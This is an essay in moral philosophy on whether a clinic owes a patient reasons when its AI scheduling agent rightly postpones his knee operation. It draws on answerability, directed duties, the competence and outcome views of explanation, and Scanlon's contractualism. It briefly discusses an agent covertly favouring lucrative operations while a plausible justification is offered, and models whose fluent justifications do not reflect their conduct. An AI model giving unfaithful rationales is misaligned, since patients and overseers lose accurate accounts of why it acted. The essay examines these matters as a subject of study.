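# Moral reasons as something owed to others: answerability and AI systems that act on people's behalf

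## What it means to owe someone a moral reason

A moral reason is a consideration that bears on whether an act is right or wrong. People often ask one another for such reasons. A patient might ask why the doctor chose a treatment, or an employee might ask why a colleague got a promotion. Moral philosophers disagree about what justifies these requests, and in particular about whether someone who has decided rightly still owes the person asking an explanation. This disagreement has become more relevant in practice as organisations let AI systems make decisions about people, because some of these systems may decide well without being able to explain why they decided as they did.

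In an invented case, a clinic uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little step-by-step supervision, to schedule operations. A software company built the agent and licenses it to the clinic. One morning the agent moves Sam's knee operation back three weeks and gives his slot to a patient who may otherwise lose the use of a hand. The delay prolongs Sam's pain but does his knee no lasting damage. The decision is right, but nobody at the clinic made it or reviewed it before the message reached Sam's phone. Sam rings the clinic and asks why his operation was moved.

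Sam may want assurance that the system decides well, so that he can trust it not to bump him again next month for no good reason. Or he may think the clinic owes him an answer because it made him wait. One way to tell these apart is to imagine handing him a flawless audit of the agent's last thousand decisions. If he only wanted assurance, he now has it, and it doesn't matter who supplied it. If he still asks "but why me?", he wants something that no track record contains. His wanting it doesn't show that anyone owes it to him, so the question remains whether anyone still owes Sam anything if the agent decides well but cannot give reasons.

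### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose a technician reads Sam the log, which shows that a new referral arrived at 6.40, the agent recalculated the list, and Sam's slot came out as the easiest to free. This is a causal explanation, an account of what produced a decision, whether or not it shows that the decision was right. A terrible decision could have an equally accurate explanation. A justification consists of considerations that show an act to be right or permissible, and that are offered for that purpose. Here, the justification is that another patient may lose the use of a hand, and Sam's knee can wait.

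The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative (or justifying) reason favours an act. A motivating reason is what the person acting took to favour it. An explanatory reason explains why the person acted, and may be neither of the other two. When Othello kills Desdemona, his belief that she has been unfaithful explains the killing, her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, and nothing justifies it. The same consideration is often more than one kind of reason. A government may tax sugary drinks to reduce child obesity, which is also a good reason to tax them. If it instead taxes them because some of its members own shares in a firm that sells low-sugar drinks, the tax may still be a good idea, but not for the reason that led to it.

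The clinic could be in the same position. Imagine a variant in which the agent favours hand operations because they earn more. The justification survives, since the other patient's hand is in just as much danger, but it no longer describes what led to the change. If the receptionist tells Sam about the hand, she gives him a sound justification and an unfaithful rationale. A faithful rationale is a stated reason that matches what in fact led the system to its output. (The definition leaves open whether a machine can take anything to count in favour of an act, as a person with a motivating reason does.)

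The word "right" is complicated by a dispute about reasons. Objectivists hold that what someone has reason to do depends only on the facts, while perspectivists hold that it depends partly on what she knows or believes. They disagree about cases like a host who serves guests a cake without knowing that it contains poison. They would also disagree about Sam if the surgeon later found that the hand had never been at risk. To avoid that dispute, we can assume that the danger to the hand is real and that the clinic's records show it.

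An act is justifiable when someone could justify it to each person affected, whether or not anyone does. Justifying is something a person does, at a particular time and to a particular listener. If the move was justifiable to Sam, it was justifiable before anyone picked up the phone, and would have been even if the call had gone unanswered. A receptionist could also speak fluently in defence of a move that was not justifiable. The difference matters because some theories of what people owe one another require only that an act be justifiable, while others require someone to give the justification.

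### Answerability and its neighbours

A person is answerable for what she did if others can properly demand her justifying reasons for it. Angela Smith gives a version of this idea in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), where a person is morally responsible for something if and only if others could intelligibly ask her to justify it. They can ask this about her actions and most of her attitudes, because these reflect her judgement about what is worth doing. Her height does not, so "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation. Smith adds that an answerable person is open to criticism only if her action or attitude also breaks a moral norm. This matters for Sam because a clinic can then be answerable for a decision in which it did nothing wrong.

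Smith's condition is also hard to apply to Sam's case, because it is unclear whose judgement the rescheduling reflects. The managers who bought the agent and set its priorities made some judgements, but none about Sam.

Much could be said about what counts as answering him, but there is a minimum requirement. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) treats an answer as reasons that at least purport to justify the act. The technician's log is therefore not an answer, however complete it is, because it doesn't purport to justify anything. A feeble excuse does, so it counts as an answer, though a poor one.

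A person can be able to give their reasons without owing them to anyone. Gardner (2011), in *Relations of Responsibility*, treats the basic kind of responsibility as the ability to truthfully state one's own reasons to anyone who cares to listen. A person can owe someone the exercise of that ability, though not the ability itself. Duff (2007), in *Answering for Crime*, defines being responsible as being answerable to those with standing, meaning people whose position entitles them to demand an answer. Gardner points out that this entitlement comes in two forms. Sam might have a right to an explanation outright, in which case the clinic should have included one in its first message. Or he might have only the right to require one, in which case the clinic's duty to explain began when he rang. Gardner is wary of demands for an account because people use them to bully and wrong-foot one another.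 Anyone who faces such a demand may fairly ask what business it is of the person making it. A stranger who read about the clinic online might struggle to answer that question, but Sam seems to have a decent answer, since he has three more weeks on a bad knee.

Accountability is a more institutional relation, in which a forum can question an actor, judge the answers and impose consequences. This definition follows Bovens, who wrote about European government in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* and wanted a test for whether an official was subject to accountability at all. On his account, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information, even if no consequences follow. The consequences can be informal. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose sanctions, but they often secure redress. Openness alone is not enough, because the clinic can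 publish its scheduling rules on its website without anyone questioning it or passing judgement. A health regulator that can summon the clinic's managers and fine them is a forum in the full sense. Sam on the telephone probably isn't, so the clinic could be answerable to him without being accountable to anyone.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to AI, treating accountability as enforceable answerability. A forum questions a responsible party about the system, judges the answers and applies sanctions, which should lead to changes in the system. Writers use "accountability" and "answerability" inconsistently. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines accountability in terms of answerability, and Smith regards accountability as simply answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others. Keeping the two terms distinct lets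 us ask whether the clinic owes Sam an answer without first settling whether anyone can make it give one.

Kiener's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* describes answerability as at most an obligation to explain one's conduct to certain others, with any blame depending on how good the explanation is. Legal liability is exposure to a legal consequence, such as punishment or an order to pay damages. Duarte D'Almeida's *O Call Me Not to Justify the Wrong* discusses Duff's view that the definition of an offence sets out what a defendant must answer for in a criminal court, and that a defence is an answer that clears her. On this view, she can be answerable without being liable to punishment. In Sam's case the decision was right, so no one is to blame for it and probably no one is liable. If blame and liability alone mattered, the clinic could reasonably end the call.

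### Owing it to Sam in particular

A directed duty is one that a person owes to someone in particular, whom they wrong if they don't meet it. Jonker (2020), *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, gives the example of a promise to help Stephanie move house. The promisor ought to help, and he also owes it to Stephanie to help. Someone who cuts down a redwood for fun may breach a duty too, but he need not have owed it to anyone. The two duties may be equally binding, so the difference between them cannot be one of strength.

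Jonker finds the difference in what should happen after a breach. Stephanie is the one who should receive an apology and redress, and who can accept the apology and forgive. Jonker objects to the rival view that she has a special standing to demand performance, because outsiders can properly demand it too, and it is sometimes good that they do, for instance when the victim is too timid to speak up. The matter is far from settled. May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, finds serious difficulties in three other families of theory, based on control, demand and interest. Jonker's proposal is still useful here because we can check who should receive an apology and redress after a breach.

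The clinic may have two duties. One is to give Sam's interests fair weight when it allocates operating slots. It met that duty, so it did not wrong him by moving his slot, though it might well say sorry that he has to wait. The other duty, if it exists, is to tell him why. Suppose the clinic never returns his call. If the duty to explain is directed, the clinic has wronged Sam by its silence, however good its scheduling, and should apologise to him for that. If the duty is undirected, a matter of good administration that keeps clinics honest, then the clinic has behaved badly without wronging Sam in particular, and an inspector's review might serve the purpose as well as a conversation with him.

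### The parties, and two ways of getting it right

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. The developer builds and trains the system, and the deployer puts it to use. Here the clinic is both principal and deployer, and the software company is the developer. An affected third party is anyone the system's actions affect, other than the principal. Sam is one, and so is the patient with the injured hand, who has no complaint. These roles depend on the situation. If Sam used his own AI assistant to look for an earlier date, he would be its principal, some other company would probably be its deployer, and patients further down the list might become affected third parties.

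Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that those who develop and use AI owe an answer to the people it affects. If those people cannot ask for one, others may ask for them. He assumes, without defending it there, that only humans can be responsible, because AI systems lack preconditions such as freedom and consciousness. If so, any text or log the clinic's agent produces is at most material for a human's answer to Sam. Someone who rejects the assumption might let the agent answer for itself.

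Deciding well differs from deciding well for the right reasons. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs by any route, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws the distinction in nearly these terms. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) instead define competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, although their tests also examine how a model picks out and weighs the relevant features of a case. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), it is contested whether we should speak of moral competence in large language models (the text-trained systems behind many AI agents) at all.

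The agent that chooses the most lucrative operation performs well in Sam's case because that operation happens to be the urgent one. It will choose wrongly when the urgent operation is not the most lucrative, so competence bears directly on Sam's wish for assurance. Competence matters less to his wish for an answer, since a competent surgeon could weigh everything correctly and still refuse to discuss her decision with him.

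One of the main views about what Sam can claim holds that moral reasons matter only for acting well, so a clinic whose agent reliably acts well doesn't also owe him its reasons. Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, holds that conduct must be justifiable to each person it affects, including Sam, whether or not he ever calls. Theories of answerability hold that the person affected may be entitled to an actual answer, in which case the clinic would still have to return Sam's call even if its schedule were perfect.

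## The view that reasons matter only for acting well

If moral reasons matter only for acting well, the clinic can tell Sam that he already has everything it owed him, since an explanation now wouldn't make the decision better. On this view, people ask for someone's reasons mainly to find out whether that person will act well next time.

The view comes in two forms. According to the competence view, being able to give reasons is part of being good at moral decisions, or at least a sign of it. According to the outcome view, good results are enough, and explanations are useful when they improve the results. The two forms differ on how far to trust an agent that can't explain itself, but under either one, Sam has no further complaint if the agent decides well.

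### Reasons as part of moral skill

The philosopher Julia Annas thinks of virtue as something like a practical skill. An apprentice electrician who merely copies her teacher will wire every house the same way, even where that is dangerous. To adapt, she has to know why her teacher put the wires where they are, so her teacher must be able to explain it. Annas likewise expects virtuous people to be able to explain why they act as they do, and thinks someone who gets things right without being able to explain why has something closer to a knack than a skill.

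Suppose the clinic employed a scheduling clerk. After watching a colleague for a week, she might pick up the rule that hand injuries are scheduled before knee injuries, and she would make a bad mistake the first time a knee became infected. If she can explain that the hand injury went first because the patient might have lost the use of the hand, she will probably see that the infected knee is urgent too. Her ability to explain the easy case is evidence about how she will handle a hard one.

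Alison Hills reaches a similar position from a puzzle about taking other people's word. Most of us would trust a stranger about train times, but there seems to be something wrong with a person who believes that a war is unjust only because a well-informed friend told him so, even if the friend is right. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses several explanations, one of which is that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make their own judgements. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, observes that most recent work takes moral understanding to be understanding why something is right or wrong. For Hills it is a set of abilities. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* lists these as giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral conclusions. A clerk who knows on good authority that Sam should wait, but has no idea why, lacks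 these abilities, so she couldn't work out what to do if the other patient had injured a foot.

Hills thinks understanding matters for several reasons. It makes people more reliable when nobody is there to advise them. It also affects how much credit they deserve. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* reports her argument that someone who merely defers to another person's moral judgement doesn't act in a morally worthy way. And understanding is part of good character. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her as saying that a virtuous person is her own moral compass, whereas a person who relies on testimony only has access to one.

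Another of her grounds, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is that someone with moral understanding can justify herself to others. This fits less well with the view that reasons matter only for acting well. Reliability, credit and character all concern how the clerk acts, but her ability to justify herself to Sam is valuable only if there is some point in doing so. A defender of the competence view could say that the point is quality control, because people tend to take more care over decisions they expect to defend. That may be true, but a strict supervisor would then fill Sam's role just as well.

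### Acting well without being able to say why

The competence view has difficulty with people who act well but can't explain why. The best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck has absorbed his town's morality, so he thinks helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance, he finds he can't. Afterwards he concludes that he is simply a bad boy. If asked for moral reasons, he would have given reasons for turning Jim in.

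Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, defines the moral worth of an action as the extent to which the agent deserves praise or blame for it. She thinks Huck deserves praise. During their journey he has come to see Jim as a person, and this is largely why he doesn't hand Jim over, although he would never put it that way. Handing Jim over would be wrong because Jim is a person, so Huck responds to the right reason without recognising it as a reason.

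Arpaly contrasts him with Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because it is good for business. We are glad of the fair prices but don't give the grocer moral credit, because he seems to do the right thing only by accident. Arpaly argues that his good conduct would still seem accidental even in a world where the profit motive never led him astray. If she is right, acting for the right reasons takes more than reliability, but it doesn't require being able to state those reasons.

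This depends on her reading of Huck. If he had felt only squeamishness that would equally have led him to protect a fleeing murderer, he would deserve less credit for his act. A defender of Annas could add that Huck isn't yet virtuous, because a boy who thinks his best impulses are wicked may suppress them next time. That seems correct, but it concerns how dependable Huck is and doesn't show that he needed the words to act for the right reason on this occasion.

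Skilled judgement raises the same difficulty in less dramatic cases. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she has noticed. Doctors weigh a patient's age, other illnesses and general condition without being able to say how much each counted. Moral judgement can work the same way, for example when a nurse senses that a frightened patient has agreed to an operation without taking in what it involves. (Not every inarticulate judgement is skilled, since people also cling to some moral verdicts after running out of reasons for them, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding.) *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* makes a related objection to Hills, arguing that her list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-personal experience. Someone who has lived with chronic pain may know what three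 more weeks would mean for Sam but be no better than anyone else at putting it into an argument.

The natural response is to weaken the competence view so that an agent must respond to the right considerations but need not be able to state them. Stating them would still be useful but imperfect evidence that the agent responds to them. This weaker view is more plausible. But suppose the clinic's agent moves operations on grounds of medical urgency, and engineers confirm this by varying the records in every way they can think of, but the agent doesn't state its reasons. On this view, the agent lacks nothing it needs to decide well, so it has nothing further to give Sam. If Sam still feels that something is missing, the competence view doesn't explain what it is.

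### When results are enough

The outcome view goes further and doesn't require the agent to respond to the right considerations, provided that the results are good. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for this view in 2019 using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, the evidence that the drug helped was much better than any theory of why it did.

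Trusting explanations can also do harm. For many years surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed it to be false. London concludes that where we know little about the underlying causes, careful testing should count for more than the ability to explain.

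Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, disputes this conclusion but states the argument for it fairly. Less accurate systems lead to worse outcomes for patients, and doctors have a duty to prevent harm, so they should choose accuracy over explainability when they can't have both. It would also be odd to hold a machine to a standard that doctors don't meet. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals routinely overestimate how well they predict and undervalue the actuarial methods that often outperform them. If so, a hospital that insists on a human who can explain himself may be sacrificing patients' health for the explanation. It is less clear how often hospitals must make this choice, because, as Buijsman notes, empirical studies haven't found a clean trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

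London wants developers to test a system for a specific task and hospitals to use it only for that task, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. A well-known case shows why. A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than simpler models did, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Caruana and colleagues took this as grounds for preferring a less accurate model that they could read and adjust. London replies that the network was right about who was likely to die given the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use its predictions to decide who needed that care. This is a good reply, although one may wonder whether anyone would have noticed the problem if nobody had been able to look inside any of the models.

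Others have extended the argument. Durán and Jongsma, whose position Buijsman also describes, hold that a doctor is justified in trusting a dose that a reliable system recommends, even if nobody can explain how the system arrived at it. They require more for reliability than good test results. A system that predicted criminality from photographs of faces might do well on a test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to criminality. Krishnan argues that people can detect discrimination from the pattern of a system's outputs, without an explanation of any single one. Buijsman compares this line of thought to what John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, in which a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. Courts sometimes convict the innocent, but a verdict can still be justified because it came from a fair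 trial. Likewise, the clinic could justify Sam's new date by pointing to how well its system allocates slots overall.

It is less clear that the medical examples support this. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't explain how it works, but she can tell her patient that she is prescribing it because people with the same illness usually improve when they take it. She lacks a causal explanation of the drug's effect, but she has a justification for her decision. So the examples show that a treatment can be justified without a known mechanism, but they don't settle whether a patient can do without the justification.

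The agent's track record would not give Sam a reason for the decision. A defender of the outcome view will say that Sam doesn't need one, because his only use for it is to check that the decision was good.

Nobody can count fair allocations for a track record the way researchers count survivors in a drug trial, because someone first has to judge whether it was right to put one patient ahead of another, and that takes moral reasons. The outcome view therefore still needs reasons, but in the design of the test instead of the individual decision. A panel of experts could settle those reasons without speaking to Sam.

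### How AI researchers test for competence

AI researchers face this problem directly, because they have to decide what a morally good output is before they can score one. Several recent papers respond by testing for competence as well as performance. The most prominent, by Julia Haas and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They start from Noam Chomsky's distinction, explained in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, between what a speaker knows about her language and how she uses it on a given occasion. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the university where the co-author Joshua May teaches, they think competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform well at scale. A hospital that wanted a model's help in allocating donated organs would need to know how the model will decide in cases that nobody has tested. Haas and colleagues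 also expect that showing how and why a model responds to a moral question would help the public to trust it. Someone who cared only about good decisions could accept both reasons.

Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing for competence. One is the "facsimile problem", which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes as the risk that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. Language models have been trained on most of the moral test questions people have written, and on commentary about them, so a good answer may show only that the model has seen the question before. The remedy is to write strange new questions, such as one involving artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother.

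Another obstacle is that morality has many dimensions. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model should change its answer for the party, but not for the day of the week on which the lie is told. The last obstacle is pluralism. UAB Reporter describes it as morality varying between domains and cultures, whereas *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes it as a model being able to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A tester would have to deal with both. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

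A tester can change a detail of a scenario and see whether a model's verdict changes, without asking the model for reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* uses this method throughout. It tested nine of the most capable models in three simulated jobs that each required a difficult choice. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site found a developing chemical leak, but its instructions told it to wait for a legal review. The researchers wrote each scenario in five different wordings and raised the stakes in five steps, up to a spill that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each combination 100 times. A model with a coherent policy would make the same decision at each step regardless of the wording, and as the leak got worse it would either keep its decision or change it once.

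No model met the paper's conditions in all three scenarios. Rewording alone, with the stakes held fixed, changed how often a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points. The scenarios are artificial, as the paper acknowledges, and a model could pass while consistently applying a terrible policy. The paper presents coherence as a minimum requirement for any acceptable policy. Still, these results count against trusting present systems to decide well, and no one had to ask the models for an explanation to get them.

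Most evaluations have focused on verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of paid online workers. Only 33 asked the models for justifications, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

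Snoswell and colleagues think this view has the wrong priorities, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions and there is often no correct verdict for a model to match. They would rather know whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can support them with adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. People can predict a system that meets these conditions and take precautions against its errors, which makes it easier to cooperate with.

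So far this is the competence view with an emphasis on living together. But Snoswell and colleagues take a further reason for wanting justifications from Scanlon, which is that people who disagree show each other respect by justifying themselves. Being perfectly predictable wouldn't show that respect, so this reason, like Hills's point about justifying oneself to others, goes beyond the claim that reasons matter only for acting well.

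In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar divides normative competence into analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and practical competence, the disposition to act as they require. A person can know what is right without being inclined to do it, or reliably do the right thing despite being hopeless at moral theory. Lazar adds that moral reasoning can sometimes involve "one thought too many", a phrase Bernard Williams used about a man who sees his wife drowning and stops to consider whether morality permits him to save her before a stranger.

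The evidence on models' analytical competence has changed quickly. In 2025 Kilov and colleagues found that several models did worse than people when morally relevant details were buried among irrelevant ones. Lazar reports a later test of 1,000 cases in which added noise made little difference to the features that models picked out, although he allows that the test may not discriminate well enough. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) introduced a test that scores a model's moral reasoning against criteria that philosophers wrote for each case. According to Lazar, the best models satisfied about 60 to 70 per cent of these criteria. When his group instead asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had, scores rose as high as 89 per cent. This suggests that the earlier scores were lower partly because the models and the philosophers had been given different tasks.

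Practical competence is harder to establish. Snoswell and colleagues think that language models' understanding of morality is far better than their behavior, and that a model's grasp of moral concepts doesn't predict its conduct. Lazar adds that current models can easily produce justifications for any side of a question. This undermines much of the case for asking them for reasons. The apprentice's explanation was good evidence because she would have struggled to give it without knowing how to wire a house. A language model can give a polished explanation whether or not it would act accordingly, so someone who only wants assurance has less to gain from asking a model for its reasons than from asking a person, and more to gain from watching what the model does.

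### Whether accuracy can do without explanations

In his reply to London, Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that outcomes are what matter. He points out that an AI system rarely produces an outcome by itself. Usually a person receives its output and then decides, so the system's accuracy alone doesn't determine how good the decisions will be.

He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those without help were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Others could reconsider their answers after seeing the output of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time, far less often than if they had always copied the system. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases.

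People can also trust a system too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate made worse decisions than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. In another study, consultants who used GPT-4 on business problems it handled poorly gave answers 23 per cent worse than those of consultants working without it.

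These studies show that accuracy alone isn't enough, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman admits that the usual techniques, such as showing which features influenced an output most, bring little or no improvement. He suspects that they fail because they don't give people real understanding, and participants who see them are indeed no better at predicting what the system will do. A few studies support him more directly. Explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check reduced overreliance. In an experiment by Spatola, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. When the chatbot became less accurate, those who had received answers without explanations kept relying on it as much as before. This evidence is encouraging for Buijsman, but there isn't much of it yet.

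His other argument concerns mistakes that come to light later. Suppose the agent's records describe Sam as retired when he is a roofer who can't work until his knee is fixed. Sam can correct that as soon as he sees the data. But suppose he accepts all the facts and thinks the agent gave too little weight to pain. He can't argue against the weighting unless somebody tells him what it was. The developer, too, will find it hard to stop an error from recurring without knowing what caused it. Over several years, a system that people can correct may do better than a slightly more accurate one that they can't.

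Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results, people who care only about outcomes have no grounds to object to it. He recommends giving AI a role in which a person can explain the final decision without explaining the machine. One health insurer, for example, lets a system pay the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without the system's help. Everyone whose claim is rejected can then talk to a person who knows why. The clinic could similarly let its agent offer patients earlier dates and leave postponements to the staff.

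The experiments on reliance have little bearing on Sam's case, since nobody reviewed the decision before it reached him. The argument about correcting mistakes does apply, because Sam may know things that the records leave out, and this gives the clinic a reason to explain itself to him. But how strong that reason is depends on how much he can help correct mistakes. If an inspector with access to the agent's records would catch the same errors sooner, then someone who cares only about good decisions should tell the clinic to send her the explanation and leave Sam's call unanswered.

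## Contractualism: conduct must be justifiable to each person affected

An inspector could find that the clinic allocates its slots well without asking whether it could defend Sam's new date to Sam. Contractualists think the rightness of the decision depends on whether it could. The best-known version of the view comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives in full, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles for regulating behaviour "that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement".

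Under contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, even if nobody has actually done so. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement, whereas he thinks it rests on facts about people's reasons for accepting or rejecting principles. So whether the clinic's decision is wrong doesn't depend on whether Sam responds with fury on the telephone or cheerfully accepts it.

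### Applying the test to Sam

The test starts with a candidate principle about what counts as a good enough reason for acting a certain way in a certain kind of situation. The clinic's principle might allow it to postpone an operation at short notice if the delay does no lasting damage and another patient needs the slot to avoid losing the use of a hand.

The next step is to ask what people in each position could say against living under that principle. Their objections must be personal, so Sam can object to three more weeks of pain and to being unable to rely on his date, but he can't object that the change makes the clinic less efficient. They must also be objections that anyone in his position would have, so it doesn't count if Sam dislikes the new date because he thinks it is unlucky.

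Then we compare Sam's objection with other people's objections to the alternatives. If the clinic never moved a booked operation, the other patient could object that she might lose the use of her hand, which is much worse than Sam's three weeks. Sam can't ignore this, because the test assumes that he shares the aim of finding principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject (Everson, 2007, *A Unified Moral Terrain?*). If Sam is reasonable, he withdraws his objection once he sees that every alternative would burden someone else more. The clinic therefore did not wrong him by moving his operation. But if the clinic could have treated the hand that evening by working an hour's overtime, Sam could reasonably reject a principle that let it take his slot instead.

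Scanlon calls this kind of justification interactive, because each person's reasons have to hold up against everyone else's. He contrasts it with Gerald Gaus's view that a moral rule must be one that each person has sufficient reason to accept by their own standards. On that view, if a single patient sincerely believed that people who injure themselves while climbing deserve no help, there could be no moral requirement to help injured climbers. Scanlon questions whether this respects the climbers.

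Scanlon's reply to an objection from Derek Parfit suggests that Sam need not give way to everyone who would gain more from the slot than he would. In Parfit's example, Grey could give an organ to White. Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more, so White's objection to going without seems stronger, yet most people think Grey may keep his organ. Scanlon replies that Parfit has considered only the effects of one transfer. If people had to hand over organs whenever someone else would benefit more, White could keep his new organ only until the next such person came along, and everyone has reason to want more security than that.

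The same reasoning applies to operation dates. Patients arrange time off work and childcare around them. If the clinic moved an operation whenever another patient would benefit slightly more, nobody could rely on a date, including the patient who had just gained one. Sam could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this, even though he can't reasonably reject the one about the hand. It takes judgement to decide how urgent another patient's need must be to justify moving an operation. Scanlon accepts this and says that moral principles are often only schemas that leave such questions open.

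According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon holds that an agent's intentions don't directly affect whether an act is permissible. A doctor may give a dying patient the only drug that will relieve her pain, which she wants although it will also kill her, even if he hopes to inherit her money. His motive reflects badly on him, but the act is still permissible. By the same reasoning, the clinic did not wrong Sam by moving his operation, even in the variant where the agent favours hand operations because they earn more. However, Sam could reasonably reject a principle that allowed clinics to rank patients by revenue, since such a ranking would sooner or later put a profitable cosmetic procedure ahead of his knee operation. So it seems the clinic was wrong to use that agent, although it was permissible to move Sam.

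### Thirty patients and one hand

Now suppose the clinic can fit in an urgent hand operation only by making thirty other patients each wait one more day. Without the operation, the patient has a 12 per cent risk of losing the hand. Someone who adds up burdens would compare thirty days of waiting with 12 per cent of a lost hand, and would favour the operation if losing a hand is worse than 250 days of waiting. Most people would agree that it is. But if three thousand patients had to wait, losing a hand would have to be worse than 25,000 days of waiting, or about 68 years, and the answer would be less obvious.

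When we compare objections one by one, it makes no difference whether there are thirty patients or three thousand. Each can object only to their own one day, since nobody has to live through all of them, so none has an objection as strong as that of the patient who may lose her hand. Contractualists think this respects what Rawls called the separateness of persons, which he accused utilitarians of ignoring.

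She probably won't lose the hand even if she has to wait, and contractualists disagree about whether to assess objections in advance, when she faces only a risk, or afterwards, when she has either lost the hand or kept it. Even if we assess her objection in advance and discount it in proportion to the risk, it is still stronger than any other patient's, provided that losing a hand is worse than about eight days of waiting.

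Assessing objections in advance can give badly wrong answers in other cases. Sophia Reibetanz imagined a hundred people working in a field that contains an unexploded mine. One other person could disarm it, but would certainly catch pneumonia doing so. If she doesn't, one of the workers will certainly suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker faces a 1 per cent risk, so each worker's discounted objection is only a tenth as strong as hers. On this approach, she could therefore reasonably refuse to help, even though everyone knows that somebody will suffer much more as a result. Scanlon assessed objections afterwards in his 1998 book, but he and most other contractualists now either assess them in advance or combine the two approaches.

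Refusing to count people also causes a problem. Suppose the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Each swimmer has the same objection to being left to drown. If we compare only single objections, it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin, but most of us think she should save the five.

Scanlon now thinks it was a mistake to compare only the strongest objection on each side. A person who wants to reject a principle has to consider everyone the rejection would burden, and their reasons add up for her as one person's reasons ordinarily do. A father, for example, may have more reason to go home early if his wife wants help and his daughter also wants him to hear her practise. The lone swimmer's reason for wanting to live balances that of one swimmer on the other rock. The other four swimmers' reasons still count against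 her, so she can't reasonably reject a principle of saving the five.

If the thirty patients' reasons can count together against the patient with the injured hand, perhaps enough one-day delays could outweigh the risk to her. Scanlon admits he has no general account of when many small burdens outweigh a large one, but he argues that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. In his example, a technician is in great pain at a television transmitter, and a company can help him only by interrupting a match that a large audience is watching. Scanlon thinks the viewers' enjoyment isn't relevant to whether the company should help the technician, so the number of viewers doesn't matter. Their enjoyment would be relevant if the company were choosing a time for routine maintenance.

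When the clinic chooses a date to repaint the operating theatre, it should likewise consider how many patients will have to wait an extra day. It can arguably ignore the same delays when someone may lose a hand. This verdict about the case seems right to me, but Scanlon concedes that relevance is broadly a moral question, and that relying on it makes his theory less explanatory.

### Why the clinic owes this to Sam

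The test is meant to explain both which acts are right and why people should care about acting rightly. Scanlon argues that we should care because we have good reason to want to live with others on terms we can justify to each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a relation of mutual recognition and connects it to the human ability to assess reasons. We respond properly to that ability in others by following principles they could not reasonably reject.

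In *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, Hieronymi notes that Scanlon already thought in 1982 that philosophers had underrated this account of moral motivation. Followers of Hobbes give a different account, on which people justify themselves to others to secure their cooperation. A clinic with only that motive could stop justifying its decisions to patients who had nowhere else to go, whereas Scanlon's contractualist would still want to be able to justify herself to them.

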